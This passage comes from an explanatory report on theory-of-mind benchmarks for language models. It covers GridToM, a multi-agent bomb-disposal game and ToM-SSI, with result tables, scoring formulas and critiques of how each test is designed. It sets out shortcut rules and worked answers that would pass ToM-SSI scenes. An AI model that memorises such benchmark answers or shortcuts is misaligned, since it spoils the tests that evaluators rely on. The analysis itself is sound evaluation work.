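The models received seven frames from each video, a written account of the events, or both. The most useful score is the share of pairs in which a model got both versions right, which would be 25% for coin flips. These are some of the first-order results:

| Who answered | Input | Door open | Door closed | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
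| People | Video and text | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| People | Video only | 84.6% | 99.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | Video and text | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o | Video only | 69.6% | 30.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | Text only | 14.2% | 100% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Text only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text only | 84.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Text only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered as though the door were closed. If the researchers had used only closed doors, it would have seemed flawless whenever it had the text. The text says that Yellow left the door open and could see everything outside, so GPT-4o had the relevant information. The researchers think the models relied too heavily on a pattern learned from false-belief tests. That would also fit Claude's mistake about Adu's flower.

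With video alone, the problem was instead that the door seemed to have little effect on GPT-4o's answers. The model got exactly one version right in about 89% of pairs, which normally means it named the same room both times, because the right answer changes with the door. Even with both video and text, it correctly answered only 75.9% of simple questions about the agents' colours and the rooms they entered.

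No model did well on the second-order questions. The best, Doubao-1.5-Pro, got both versions right in 51% of pairs from text alone, down from 100% on the first-order questions. GPT-4o rose from 14.2% to 39.9%. These results warrant some caution because the two printed examples of the true-belief version seem to have their answers swapped. In one, White sees that Yellow's door is open as White leaves the red room, yet the listed answer is that White thinks Yellow still believes White is there. People scored 99.9% on the true-belief questions, so the mistake may be limited to the examples.

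The researchers also looked inside two small open models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. They trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information around inside a model, to tell correct accounts of an agent's belief from incorrect ones. Probes on many heads in the middle and later layers did this accurately, which the researchers took as evidence that the models represent what different agents believe.

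That conclusion may be too strong. For the closed-door scenes, the correct examples used Yellow's restricted view and the incorrect ones used the full view. A probe could tell these apart by detecting whether part of the view was missing, without detecting a belief.

Intervening on the models gives somewhat better evidence. When the researchers shifted the activity of the most sensitive attention heads in the direction the probes had found, LLaVA-Next-Video's score for getting both versions right rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, and Qwen2-VL's rose from 23.6% to 31.2%. The directions affect the answers, but LLaVA-Next-Video still scored below chance.

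Several of the same researchers later moved from grids to first-person videos of real activities. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that findings from simulated worlds may not hold in natural settings. A refined version of the method raised LLaVA-Next-Video's accuracy on belief questions from 38.9% to 45.3%, compared with about 72% for people. Random changes to the same model had almost no effect.

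## A bomb-disposal game in which teammates broadcast messages

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) had three copies of a language model play a cooperative game, send each other messages, and answer questions during the game about what their teammates knew. In the 2023 pilot and GridToM, by contrast, the model judges a scene from outside, and no agent learns anything from what another agent says.

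The game takes place in five rooms linked by hallways rather than on a grid, and an agent's position is the room it is in. It belongs in this report because, as in the grid tests, a model has to work out who knows what from the messages agents send.

### How the game works

The agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, have to find and defuse five bombs. Each bomb has one, two or three coloured phases, and the team must apply wire cutters of the matching colours in the right order. Alpha has red and green cutters, Bravo has green and blue, and Charlie has blue and red, so some bombs need two agents. The team earns 10 points per phase for each bomb it defuses, up to 90 in total.

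On its turn, an agent can move to a linked room, inspect a bomb to learn its colour sequence, or use a cutter. It can also send a message, which goes to both teammates wherever they are. Before each turn, a program describes in words the round, the team's score, the result of the agent's last action, the contents of its room, its teammates' locations and any new messages. The description leaves out what the teammates did and found, so they have to report it themselves.

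The models also had very little memory. Their input contained only the rules and the previous two rounds, so a bomb sequence that an agent learned in round 3 would soon disappear from it. In one version of the experiment, Li and colleagues therefore gave each agent a written belief state, a summary that the agent kept in its input and rewrote after every observation. The summary covered the links between rooms, the teammates' locations, everyone's cutters and whatever the agent knew about each bomb, but it had no entry for what the teammates knew. The researchers wrote the opening summary to show the format, but gave no rules for updating it.

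### Following one discovery

Suppose Alpha is in Room 5 with Bomb 3, and Charlie is in Room 6. Alpha inspects the bomb and learns that its sequence is red, then blue. Alpha has no blue cutter, so it needs help.

An agent picks its action and writes its message in the same reply, before it sees how the action turned out. Alpha can announce the inspection while making it, but can't report the sequence until its next turn. What Charlie should know depends on what Alpha has said so far:

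| What Alpha has done | Does Charlie know the sequence? | Is Charlie aware that Alpha knows it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected the bomb without saying so | No | No, though Charlie might guess |
| Announced the inspection while making it | No | Probably |
| Reported the sequence | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, Charlie doesn't know the sequence but has good reason to think Alpha does, so Charlie knows whom to ask. Once Alpha reports the sequence, Bravo knows it too.

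Announcing actions in advance can also mislead. If Alpha says it is moving to a room but the rules don't allow the move, both teammates receive a false message.

### Asking questions during play

Each time an agent acted, Li and colleagues asked it whether a particular teammate was aware of the consequence. The questions were about the contents of a room, a bomb's sequence, a change in a bomb's state or the defusing of a phase. There were three versions of each question:

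| Type | Example of a question to Alpha |
|---|---|
| Introspection | Do you know the sequence of Bomb 3? |
| First-order | Does Charlie know the sequence of Bomb 3? |
| Second-order | Is Charlie aware that you know the sequence of Bomb 3? |

Human annotators decided the correct answers after reading the full record of the game. They considered whether the teammate was in the room and saw what happened, whether it had been there before, and whether anyone had told it. They discussed ambiguous cases to keep their standard consistent.

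These are the shares of answers that the annotators judged correct:

| Type of question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| First-order | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Second-order | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

In one question, Alpha had just entered Room 5, where Charlie had been before moving to Room 6. Asked whether Charlie knew what was in Room 5, GPT-4 correctly answered that Charlie knew only what the room had contained before Charlie left. GPT-3.5 overlooked Charlie's earlier visit.

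GPT-3.5's second-order score is strangely low. The questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing should get about half of them right if the answers are evenly split. Li and colleagues don't explain the low score. GPT-3.5 may have kept giving the same wrong answer, or the annotators may have marked it down for bad explanations.

The differences between the models are hard to interpret because the three teams answered different questions, which depended on what each team did in the game. A team that makes more failed moves gets more of the confusing questions. The belief state may therefore have raised GPT-4's scores partly by reducing its failed moves, and with them the number of confusing questions it had to answer.

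Unlike the agents, the annotators also saw everything. If Charlie had inspected Bomb 3 earlier without mentioning it, the correct answer would be that Charlie knows the sequence, but Alpha would have no way to tell. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key is an approximation because it assumes that agents process information as a rational person would. They suggest comparing what one agent thinks a teammate believes with the teammate's own written belief state.

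The benchmark *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this with Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from the others. Each player who gave a hint wrote down its reason and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down its actual interpretation, and another language model scored how well these statements matched. All 14 models did better at interpreting hints than at predicting the recipient's interpretation. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 87 out of 100 for interpreting and 68 for predicting. With this method, researchers don't have to guess what a player ought to believe, but copies of one model may agree only because they reason similarly.

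Asking agents for their beliefs at fixed moments makes comparisons between models fairer. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, did so during meetings in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which crewmates try to identify an impostor. The reported beliefs showed that ratings based on wins correlated strongly with how well models detected impostors (0.81) but only weakly with how well they deceived others when playing the impostor (0.22).

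### How well the teams played

Li and colleagues compared the language models with three other teams. One moved at random. Another was trained for 45 million time steps with MAPPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The third was run by a central planning program that controlled all three agents, with perfect information sharing between them. Each game lasted at most 30 rounds.

| Team | Score (out of 90) | Rounds | Valid actions |
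|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38 | 30.0 | Not given |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with belief state | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| MAPPO | 90 | 11.0 | Not given |
| Planner | 90 | 6.0 | Not given |

GPT-4 nearly matched MAPPO without any training on the game, which was notable at the time. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because both language models date from March 2023 and each version played only three games. GPT-3.5's lead over random play is also well within the variation between random games.

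The models made two main kinds of mistake. They overlooked facts far from the end of their input, and so tried to enter rooms that weren't directly connected to the one they were in or use cutters they didn't have. They also made up facts about the game, for instance by looking for a bomb the team had already defused or stating a sequence nobody had inspected.

Such mistakes led to the hardest questions about knowledge. In one game, Alpha told the team it was moving to Room 8, which it couldn't reach. The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8. Alpha didn't know, but Charlie might think it did because of the message. Charlie could also see Alpha's location, though, and might realise that the move had failed. GPT-4 with the belief state answered that Charlie might expect Alpha to learn the room's contents eventually, and missed that Alpha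 had never arrived. Even the annotators' model answer switches from Room 8 to Room 5 partway through, apparently by mistake.

### What the written belief state changed

The belief state halved the share of invalid actions, from 28% to 14%, but this explains only a small part of the faster play. Each GPT-4 agent made about 20 valid actions per game without the belief state (28.3 × 0.718) and about 11 with it. Most of the actions it eliminated were therefore valid but unnecessary, which fits with agents no longer forgetting what they had found.

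The question scores are consistent with this. Introspection rose by 17 percentage points and first-order accuracy by 20, but second-order accuracy rose by only 5. The summary helps an agent remember the map, the bombs and its teammates' locations, which is useful for judging what Charlie knows but much less so for judging what Charlie thinks Alpha knows.

Li and colleagues proposed extending the summary to teammates' beliefs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built agents that do this in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*. When Bob says he found an apple in the bedroom, Alice records that Bob believes the apple is there, and she sends a message only if she expects their beliefs or plans to clash. Pairs of GPT-4o agents finished household tasks in 52 steps on average, compared with 68 without the component that updates and predicts beliefs. That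 component also handles beliefs about the house, so the difference doesn't show how much tracking the teammate contributed. Wang and colleagues also found that a model can write a false belief into its record and then act on it.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison, using simulated workplace conversations in which some facts were confidential. One version of the agents kept running notes on what each colleague knew and wanted. A control version kept notes about its own plans, with the same structure, length and update frequency. On a combined measure of sharing, asking, speed and privacy that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.15 without notes, 0.33 with notes about itself and 0.40 with notes about others. Most of the gain came from keeping organised notes at all, with a smaller gain from tracking other agents. GPT-5 gained less from notes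 about others, going from 0.53 to 0.61.

Li and colleagues had no such control. Their belief state contained almost nothing about other minds, so better memory probably explains most of the improvement in first-order answers.

### Why broadcasting makes tracking easier

When every message reaches everyone, a model doesn't have to work out who heard it. It can keep one list of messages for the whole team and add what each agent saw. When hearing is limited, it needs a separate list for each agent and has to check everyone's position whenever someone speaks. A message then has four possible audiences in a team of three (neither teammate, either one, or both) and sixteen in a team of five.

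Broadcasting also removes the most uncertain part of SymmToM's knowledge matrix, the guess about what others said out of earshot. If Ann had broadcast the Font Choice in the design studio, Carla would have known exactly what Bob had learned.

The advantage is greater for second-order questions. If Alpha visits Bravo and Charlie separately and tells each of them the sequence, both know it, but neither can be sure that the other does. If Alpha broadcasts it, and everyone knows that messages reach the whole team, the sequence can become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Logicians model the two cases as different actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes methods for working out how public and private announcements change each agent's knowledge.

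In Li and colleagues' game, Alpha can often answer a second-order question by checking whether it announced the fact. It may not need to check this when the question is about a room's contents, because Charlie can see which room Alpha is in. This might help explain why GPT-4 without the belief state did slightly better on second-order questions than on first-order ones.

An agent that has received a message may still not know what it said. The model playing Charlie had a memory of two rounds, so it could lose a message that the annotators counted as known. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) raises the related problem that an agent may fail to reach the right answer even from a teammate's complete observations.

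Broadcasting also has a drawback, since one false announcement misleads the whole team at once. Limiting the range of messages would contain the error, but it can also leave agents with outdated information. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of household agents that could pool their knowledge of objects only while in the same room. Pooling cut the time they needed by up to 25%, with little change in how often they succeeded. But the shared record didn't show which agent had supplied a fact, whereas a message from a named teammate lets the listener know who else has the information. The weakest of the four models did worst when it had the shared record but couldn't see what its partner was doing.

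GPT-4's errors in the bomb game came from losing track of who had seen what and of whether an announced action had really happened. They can't have come from misjudging who could hear a message, because everyone was always within earshot. *ToM-SSI* reintroduces the need to track who can hear.

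## ToM-SSI: how the scenes, questions and scores are built

Bortoletto and colleagues adapted SymmToM's setting, where agents see the whole grid but hear only their neighbours, into a multiple-choice test for language models. A model reads about a scene in which someone speaks or moves, then answers questions about one target agent, rather than playing a game for points.

Every scene has three or four agents and four information pieces. The prompt sets out these rules:

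- Each agent starts with some of the pieces, and everyone knows who started with what.
- Agents can see each other's positions and movements, but a message reaches only those in the eight cells around the speaker.
- By default, agents want to learn the pieces they lack and to tell others the pieces those others lack. The prompt can give the target agent a different attitude.
- Nobody moves or speaks except as the prompt describes.

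Because starting knowledge is public, an agent can only be unsure about what the others have learned since the start. ToM-SSI has none of SymmToM's recharge bases, so agents don't forget anything.

Each scene has three questions. The percept question is yes-or-no and usually asks whether one agent learns what another said. The belief question asks what the target agent thinks someone still lacks or has said. The intention question asks whom the target agent will approach or what she will say next. Bortoletto and colleagues don't ask about desires, because the prompt already states them. Each question comes in its own prompt, which repeats the whole scene.

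The benchmark has five tasks with 1,200 questions each, 6,000 in total. At three questions per scene, that makes 400 scenes per task.

### The design-studio scene

The paper's main worked example comes from the single-message task. Four graphic designers, A0 to A3, stand on a 6×6 grid. A1 is in the top row, and A2, the target agent, is directly below A1. A3 is four cells to the left of A2, and A0 is four cells below A2.

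| Known at the start? | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Concept | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Font Choice | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Color Scheme | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback Loop | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A1 then says "Feedback Loop". A2 is in the next cell, so the answer to the percept question is that she learns it. She now has three pieces and lacks only Font Choice, which answers the belief question.

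For the intention question, the model must choose which designer A2 is most likely to approach. The answer key uses a utility function, a formula that gives each option a score:

U(k) = |K(k) − K(A2)| + |K(A2) − K(k)|

K(A2) is the set of pieces A2 knows, and K(k) is the set she believes designer k knows. The first term counts the pieces she could learn from k, and the second counts the pieces she could share. The score is therefore the number of pieces that only one of them knows.

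| A2 approaches | She could learn | She could share | Score | Score if she had missed the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Font Choice | Color Scheme, Feedback Loop | 3 | 2 |
| A3 | Font Choice | Design Concept | 2 | 3 |
| A1 | Nothing | Color Scheme | 1 | 2 |

The right answer is A0. A solver who thinks A2 missed the message will believe she still lacks two pieces, both of which A3 has, and will pick A3. The scene is well designed in this respect because a mistake about who heard the message leads to a particular wrong answer.

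The formula counts learning a piece and sharing a piece equally, but A0 would win under any weighting that gives both some value, because A0 and A3 can each teach A2 one piece and A0 can receive one more than A3. The formula ignores walking distance. Bortoletto and colleagues designed the tasks so that the number of steps wouldn't matter, and A0 and A3 are equally far from A2 here.

### Two messages at once

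In the simultaneous-message task, the target agent watches two others talk but is too far away to hear them. In one printed scene, set in a newsroom, A2 knows all four pieces of information: Breaking News, Press Release, Eyewitness Account and Photograph. A3 lacks only Press Release, and A1 and A0 each lack only Photograph. A3 and A1 are next to each other, and A3 says "Photograph" while A1 says "Press Release".

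Answering the belief question takes second-order reasoning. It asks what A2 thinks A3 and A1 are still missing. She didn't hear either message, but she knows what each of them started with and that both want to help. Each had exactly one useful thing to tell the other, so she should conclude that neither is missing anything now.

That leaves A0 as the only reporter worth approaching. A2 has nothing left to learn, so her score for each reporter is the number of pieces she could share with them. A0 scores 1 and the others score 0. If a solver overlooks the exchange, all three reporters score 1 and the solver has to guess.

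### A message that could be either of two things

The uncertain-message task resembles Carla's problem in the earlier poster example. Suppose Carla and Ann both know Page Size, Font Choice and Colour Palette, while Bob knows Page Size and a fourth piece, Deadline. Bob stands next to Ann, who tells him the Font Choice while Carla watches from out of earshot. Bob then walks over to Carla.

Carla knows that Bob lacked two pieces and that Ann could have given him either. The belief question asks which piece she thinks Ann told him, and the intention question asks which piece she will tell him herself. The rule for a cooperative message is to say something the speaker knows and the listener is believed to lack:

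cooperative message: K(speaker) − K(listener)

Based on what Bob started with, the possible answers are Font Choice and Colour Palette. Carla has no way to choose between them, so either counts as correct for both questions.

This task is supposed to test uncertainty, but the model never has to express any because each answer option is a single piece of information. There is no option such as "Font Choice or Colour Palette, but she can't tell which". The prompt reports that Ann said "Font Choice", so a model that wrongly assumes Carla heard it will answer "Font Choice" to the belief question and be marked right.

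### An obstructive target agent

The obstructive task uses the same kind of scene, except that Carla now wants to keep the others from learning anything. Ann still has the default, helpful attitude. The percept and belief questions work as before, but Carla's message should now be something Bob already knows:

obstructive message: K(speaker) ∩ K(listener)

The symbol ∩ means the pieces that are in both sets. Page Size is the only piece that Carla and Bob both started with, so she will say "Page Size". Repeating the Font Choice would be harmless, because Ann has just told Bob, but Carla doesn't know that. For all she knows, Ann said "Colour Palette" and Bob still hasn't heard the Font Choice.

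This version has only one correct answer, which makes it a better test than the cooperative version of whether a solver recognizes that Carla didn't hear Ann. A solver who thinks Carla did hear her would consider two messages safe and might choose the wrong one.

### Helping one agent but not another

In the mixed-attitude task, the target agent wants one agent to learn and another not to. The paper illustrates it with an art gallery:

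| Artist | Knows at the start | A2's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| A2 (target) | All four pieces | |
| A1 | Technique Explanation, Inspiration Story | Wants A1 to learn |
| A0 | Technique Explanation, Inspiration Story, Art Piece Title | Doesn't want A0 to learn |

A0 moves one cell, which brings it next to A1. The percept question in this task is whether those two can now communicate, and they can. The belief question asks what A2 thinks A0 is missing, which is Material Source. For the intention question, A2 needs a message that is new to A1 but not to A0:

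mixed message: (K(A2) − K(A1)) ∩ (K(A2) ∩ K(A0))

A1 doesn't know "Material Source" or "Art Piece Title". If A2 said "Material Source", A1 could pass it on to A0, so A2 will say "Art Piece Title", which A0 already knows.

The intention question requires a model to account for the next message and for two listeners with opposite interests. But the rules also say that nobody speaks outside the listed events. Read literally, this might mean that A1 won't pass anything on, in which case Material Source would be safe too. Art Piece Title is still the better answer because it is safe whether or not A1 passes anything on.

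The three questions are also less connected in the gallery than in the design studio, where A2's belief depended on hearing the message and her next move depended on that belief. In the gallery, nobody speaks before the questions, so the belief question only requires reading A0's starting list. The rule for the mixed message doesn't involve positions, so the answer is the same whether or not A0 moved.

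### Two definitions of "adjacent"

Bortoletto and colleagues define the hearing range twice, and the definitions disagree. The prompt uses the eight cells around the speaker, including the diagonal ones. The paper's formula, where Δx and Δy are the differences between two agents' column and row numbers, is:

1 ≤ |Δx| + |Δy| ≤ 2

A cell directly beside the speaker has a total of 1 and a diagonal neighbour has a total of 2, so the formula covers all eight neighbours. But the four cells two steps away in a straight line also have a total of 2, which brings the count to twelve. The formula was probably meant to include the diagonal neighbours but not these four cells. A formula that matches the prompt would be max(|Δx|, |Δy|) = 1. Sclar and colleagues define hearing in SymmToM the same way, using a square block centred on each agent.

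In the design studio, no two agents are exactly two cells apart in a straight line, so both definitions give the same result. Going by the printed layouts, the choice of definition affects only the mixed-attitude task. Its three agents stand in one line, with A2 next to A1, then an empty cell, then A0. When A0 steps into the empty cell, it is beside A1 and two cells from A2.

| Can they hear each other? | Prompt's rule | Paper's formula |
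|---|---|---|
| A0 and A1, before the move | No | Yes |
| A0 and A1, after the move | Yes | Yes |
| A0 and A2, before the move | No | No |
| A0 and A2, after the move | No | Yes |

The correct answers stay the same, but the formula would make the task easier. A solver could ignore the move and still get the percept question right, because A0 and A1 would have been in range from the start. A0 would also overhear A2 directly, so the solver wouldn't need to anticipate A1 passing the message on.

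Models receive only the prompt's rule, so the slip shouldn't have affected their scores. But anyone who builds new scenes from the formula could introduce errors. For example, if A2 had stood two cells below A1 in the design studio, she would have heard the message and approached A0 under the formula, but missed it and approached A3 under the prompt's rule.

### How the code generates scenes

A program produces all the scenes from four small layouts, which Bortoletto and colleagues call minimal templates and adapted from SymmToM. The uncertain-message and obstructive tasks share one. Each template comes with a distribution of starting knowledge and a correct answer, and the program then varies the details:

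1. It lengthens the gaps between agents by zero to three cells.
2. It turns the grid by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, mirrors it horizontally or vertically, or swaps its rows and columns.
3. It shuffles the agents' labels and the names of the pieces, so the target agent isn't always A0.
4. It picks a social setting, such as a newsroom or a charity bake sale.
5. It picks a wording for the question and shuffles the answer options.

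In the template for the single-message task, the speaker is directly below the target agent, and the other two agents are three cells above the target and three cells to the target's right. The four designers in the design studio are arranged the same way, except that the grid is turned upside down and each three-cell gap is one cell longer.

The researchers wrote five settings by hand and used GPT-4o to generate 115 more, each with four suitable pieces of information. That makes 120, although the paper gives the total as 121. Three people checked every setting. The settings make the prompts more varied, but the rules are the same in all of them, whether the scene is a design studio or a newsroom.

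The wording varies most in the percept questions. One version asks whether the statement "After the Event, A0 learns what A1 communicated" is true. Others insert "NOT" into the statement, ask whether it is false, or do both. Doing both tests whether the model can handle double negation as well as whether it can tell what A0 heard. Questions in the released dataset appear in two formats, and the program chooses between them at random to avoid bias.

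Every scene also has a text version and an image version. The text version shows the grid as rows of characters, and the image version replaces those rows with a picture. Both versions give the starting knowledge, attitude, events and question in writing. The picture only has to show where everyone is standing, so comparing a model's scores on the two versions shows how well it reads positions from each.

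Bortoletto and colleagues have published the questions, the images and the code. They updated the data files in February 2026, five months after the paper first appeared, so anyone comparing a new model with the published scores should check that the questions have not changed.

### The same few puzzles

The shuffling stops a model from succeeding by, for example, always choosing A0 or option B, but it doesn't change the underlying puzzle. Four gap lengths and six transformations give at most 24 layouts per template, and the starting knowledge seems to have the same structure throughout a task. The paper prints two mixed-attitude scenes, one in the art gallery and one at a tech conference. They are the same problem with different labels: Art Piece Title in the first corresponds to Q&A Session in the second, and Material Source to Future Trends.

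That leaves some simple shortcuts:

- **Single message:** the agent to approach stands on the opposite side of the target agent from the speaker.
- **Simultaneous messages:** nobody who spoke is missing anything, and the agent to approach is the one who stayed silent.
- **Mixed attitudes:** the piece to say is the one that exactly two of the three agents know.

A single question with no examples gives a model no basis for using these rules, so they don't necessarily undermine the published scores. They matter more if a developer trains a model on such scenes or puts several solved ones in the prompt. Testing that model with new names and settings wouldn't show whether it had learned to reason about what agents know or had only learned the rules.

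There may also be fewer than 6,000 different questions. The uncertain-message and obstructive tasks share the same scenes and the same percept and belief questions, and every model got identical scores on those questions in both tasks. The researchers most likely ran these questions once and counted the results twice, in which case there are 5,200 different questions.

### The PBI score and what guessing would earn

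The main measure is the PBI score, the share of scenes in which a model answers all the percept, belief and intention questions correctly. Bortoletto and colleagues also report a PB score, which requires only the percept and belief answers to be right.

All-or-nothing scores of this kind predate *ToM-SSI*. ToMi, a 2019 collection of Sally-Anne-style stories, counted a story as correct only if the model answered every question about it correctly, and *FANToM* has a score that requires correct answers to five types of question about the same fact. Testing perception separately from belief is more recent. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) labeled who perceived each sentence or remark in both benchmarks. Eight models averaged 78% accuracy at identifying the perceivers in the ToMi stories and 93% in the *FANToM* conversations. They still did poorly on questions about false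 beliefs, even when the prompt listed the correct perceivers.

Jung and colleagues' design can isolate the step from percept to belief because it gives the model the percepts. In *ToM-SSI* the model has to work them out, so a wrong belief answer could come from an error in the percepts or in the step from percept to belief. The percept question helps identify which, but not conclusively, because the model answers it in a separate prompt and may reason differently there.

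A PBI score can be much lower than the three accuracies behind it. If a model gets 90% of each type of question right, its PBI score is 90% when its errors all fall in the same scenes, about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) when they are independent, and 70% when they never overlap. A low PBI score can therefore mean that a model is weak on one type of question or that it makes scattered mistakes on all three, and readers need the separate accuracies to tell which.

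Guessing earns very little. In the single-message task, the percept question has two options, the belief question has four and the intention question has three, so the chance of guessing all three is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/3, or about 4%. The other tasks differ because some have two accepted answers or offer pieces of information instead of agents as options:

| Task | Percept | Belief | Intention | All three |
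|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.2% |
| Simultaneous messages | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.2% |
| Uncertain message | 1/2 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 12.5% |
| Obstructive | 1/2 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 6.3% |
| Mixed attitudes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3.1% |

The average is about 6%. These figures assume the usual four pieces as options, because the paper prints no full prompt for the uncertain-message and obstructive tasks. A score of 12% is roughly chance level in the uncertain-message task but three times chance in the single-message task, so the raw scores aren't directly comparable between tasks.

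With 400 scenes per task, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The uncertainty about a model's ability is larger because the scenes are variations on only a few puzzles.

### How far a solver gets by ignoring distance

Besides random guessing, another useful baseline is a solver that reads the questions carefully and applies the utility rules perfectly, but assumes that everyone hears everything, as they do in the bomb-disposal game. This solver ought to fail a benchmark built around limited hearing.

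In all five tasks, as the paper describes them, the two agents in the percept question are within range of each other at the relevant moment. The correct answer switches between yes and no only because the question's wording changes. A model that always assumed the agents were in range would therefore get every percept question right, and no scene tests whether it recognises that a listener too far from the speaker learns nothing.

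It would also get the belief questions right. In the design studio, A2 heard the message. In the newsroom, A2 correctly infers what she would have known if she had heard it. In the uncertain-message and obstructive tasks, the piece Ann named is one of the two accepted answers. In the art gallery, nobody has said anything yet.

The solver would have difficulty with only some of the intention questions. If all four designers had heard "Feedback Loop", A0 and A3 would tie at 2 points each, so the solver would be right half the time. In the newsroom, everybody would already know everything, so it would have a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. In the obstructive task, it would have to choose at random between Page Size and Font Choice. It would answer every uncertain-message and mixed-attitude question correctly. If it broke ties at random, its PBI scores would be 50%, 33%, 100%, 50%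 and 100%, for an average of 67%.

Nothing suggests that real models reason this way, and the prompt states plainly who can hear. The calculation matters for what a high score would prove. *ToM-SSI* is good at catching a solver that overlooks a message an agent did hear, because that solver gets the percept question wrong. It is much weaker at catching one that credits an agent with a message it didn't hear. The non-merging condition in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* is meant to rule out this second error, and Bortoletto and colleagues argue that their tasks meet that condition.

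A small addition to the generator would close most of this gap. GridToM pairs each closed-door scene with an open-door one, and *ToM-SSI* could do the same with distance. If A1 stood three cells away from A2 in the design studio and nothing else changed, A2 would not hear "Feedback Loop", she would still lack two pieces, and the designer to approach would become A3. A solver that ignores distance would fail the percept question in the new scene, and a model would have to get both scenes right to show that it had used the hearing range.

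## ToM-SSI: what the models got right and wrong

Bortoletto and colleagues ran 17 language models on the benchmark and gave a sample of the questions to 20 people. Each person answered 45 questions, or three scenes from each task, so the human scores rest on 60 scenes per task, compared with 400 for the models. People saw the grid as a picture. Most of the models that can process images took the test twice, once with pictures and once with text. These are some of the PBI scores:

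| Who answered | Grid | Single message | Simultaneous messages | Uncertain message | Obstructive | Mixed attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Picture | 85.0% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Text | 42.5% | 13.2% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 39.8% | 11.2% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Text | 34.5% | 24.8% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
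| o4-mini | Picture | 8.8% | 4.0% | 32.8% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.5% | 23.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Picture | 6.2% | 3.5% | 18.2% | 18.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | Picture | 9.5% | 1.0% | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.0% |

People averaged 80% across the five tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model with text, at 50%, and o4-mini was the best with pictures, at 19%.

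On mixed attitudes, Claude scored 73.3%, within two points of people. The comparison needs some care because Claude's score is based on 60 scenes, 44 of them correct, and has a margin of error of about 11 points. Claude also read the scenes as text grids, and it scored 11.8% when given the pictures that people saw.

People made most of their mistakes on the intention questions. In the mixed-attitude task, they got every percept question and 97% of the belief questions right, but only 73% of the intention questions. Some may have taken literally the rule that nobody speaks outside the listed events, which would have given them no reason to worry that a listener would pass a secret on.

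### Where Claude lost points with text

The separate accuracies show that Claude's weaknesses were quite different from people's:

| Task | Percept: people / Claude | Belief: people / Claude | Intention: people / Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 98.3% / 85.2% | 98.3% / 100% | 85.0% / 49.0% |
| Simultaneous messages | 98.3% / 75.2% | 88.3% / 21.2% | 85.0% / 75.5% |
| Uncertain message | 96.7% / 64.5% | 98.3% / 99.8% | 86.7% / 95.5% |
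| Obstructive | 98.3% / 64.5% | 98.3% / 99.8% | 81.7% / 95.2% |
| Mixed attitudes | 100% / 84.5% | 96.7% / 100% | 73.3% / 85.2% |

In the last three tasks, Claude did better than people on the intention questions, which are supposed to be the hardest. It fell behind people on PBI only because it got many of the yes-or-no percept questions wrong. If it had matched people's percept accuracy in the uncertain-message task, and errors were independent, its PBI score on that task would have been about 92%.

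Other models also did worse on the percept question shared by the uncertain-message and obstructive tasks. GPT-4o fell from 98.0% in the single-message task to 60.0%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 71.8% to 12.8%. The layout may be the reason. The speaker and listener are in cells that share a side in the single-message template, but touch only at a corner in the template for the other two tasks. Under the prompt's rules, diagonal neighbours can hear, but a model that overlooks this will conclude that the listener learned nothing. Or the models may have checked the wrong moment, because the listener walks away after hearing the message.

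The single-message task has the opposite pattern. GPT-4o got 98.0% of the percept questions and 98.8% of the belief questions right, but only 41.2% of the intention questions. In the design studio, it would typically answer correctly that A2 heard "Feedback Loop" and still needs Font Choice, then send her to the wrong designer. Bortoletto and colleagues don't analyse these errors, but a model could make them by considering only what A2 can learn. Both A0 and A3 know Font Choice, and A0 is the better option only because A2 has more to tell A0. A model that ignored what A2 can share would have to guess between the two and would be right about half the time, close to the scores of Claude (49.0%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (48.5%).

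### Simultaneous messages

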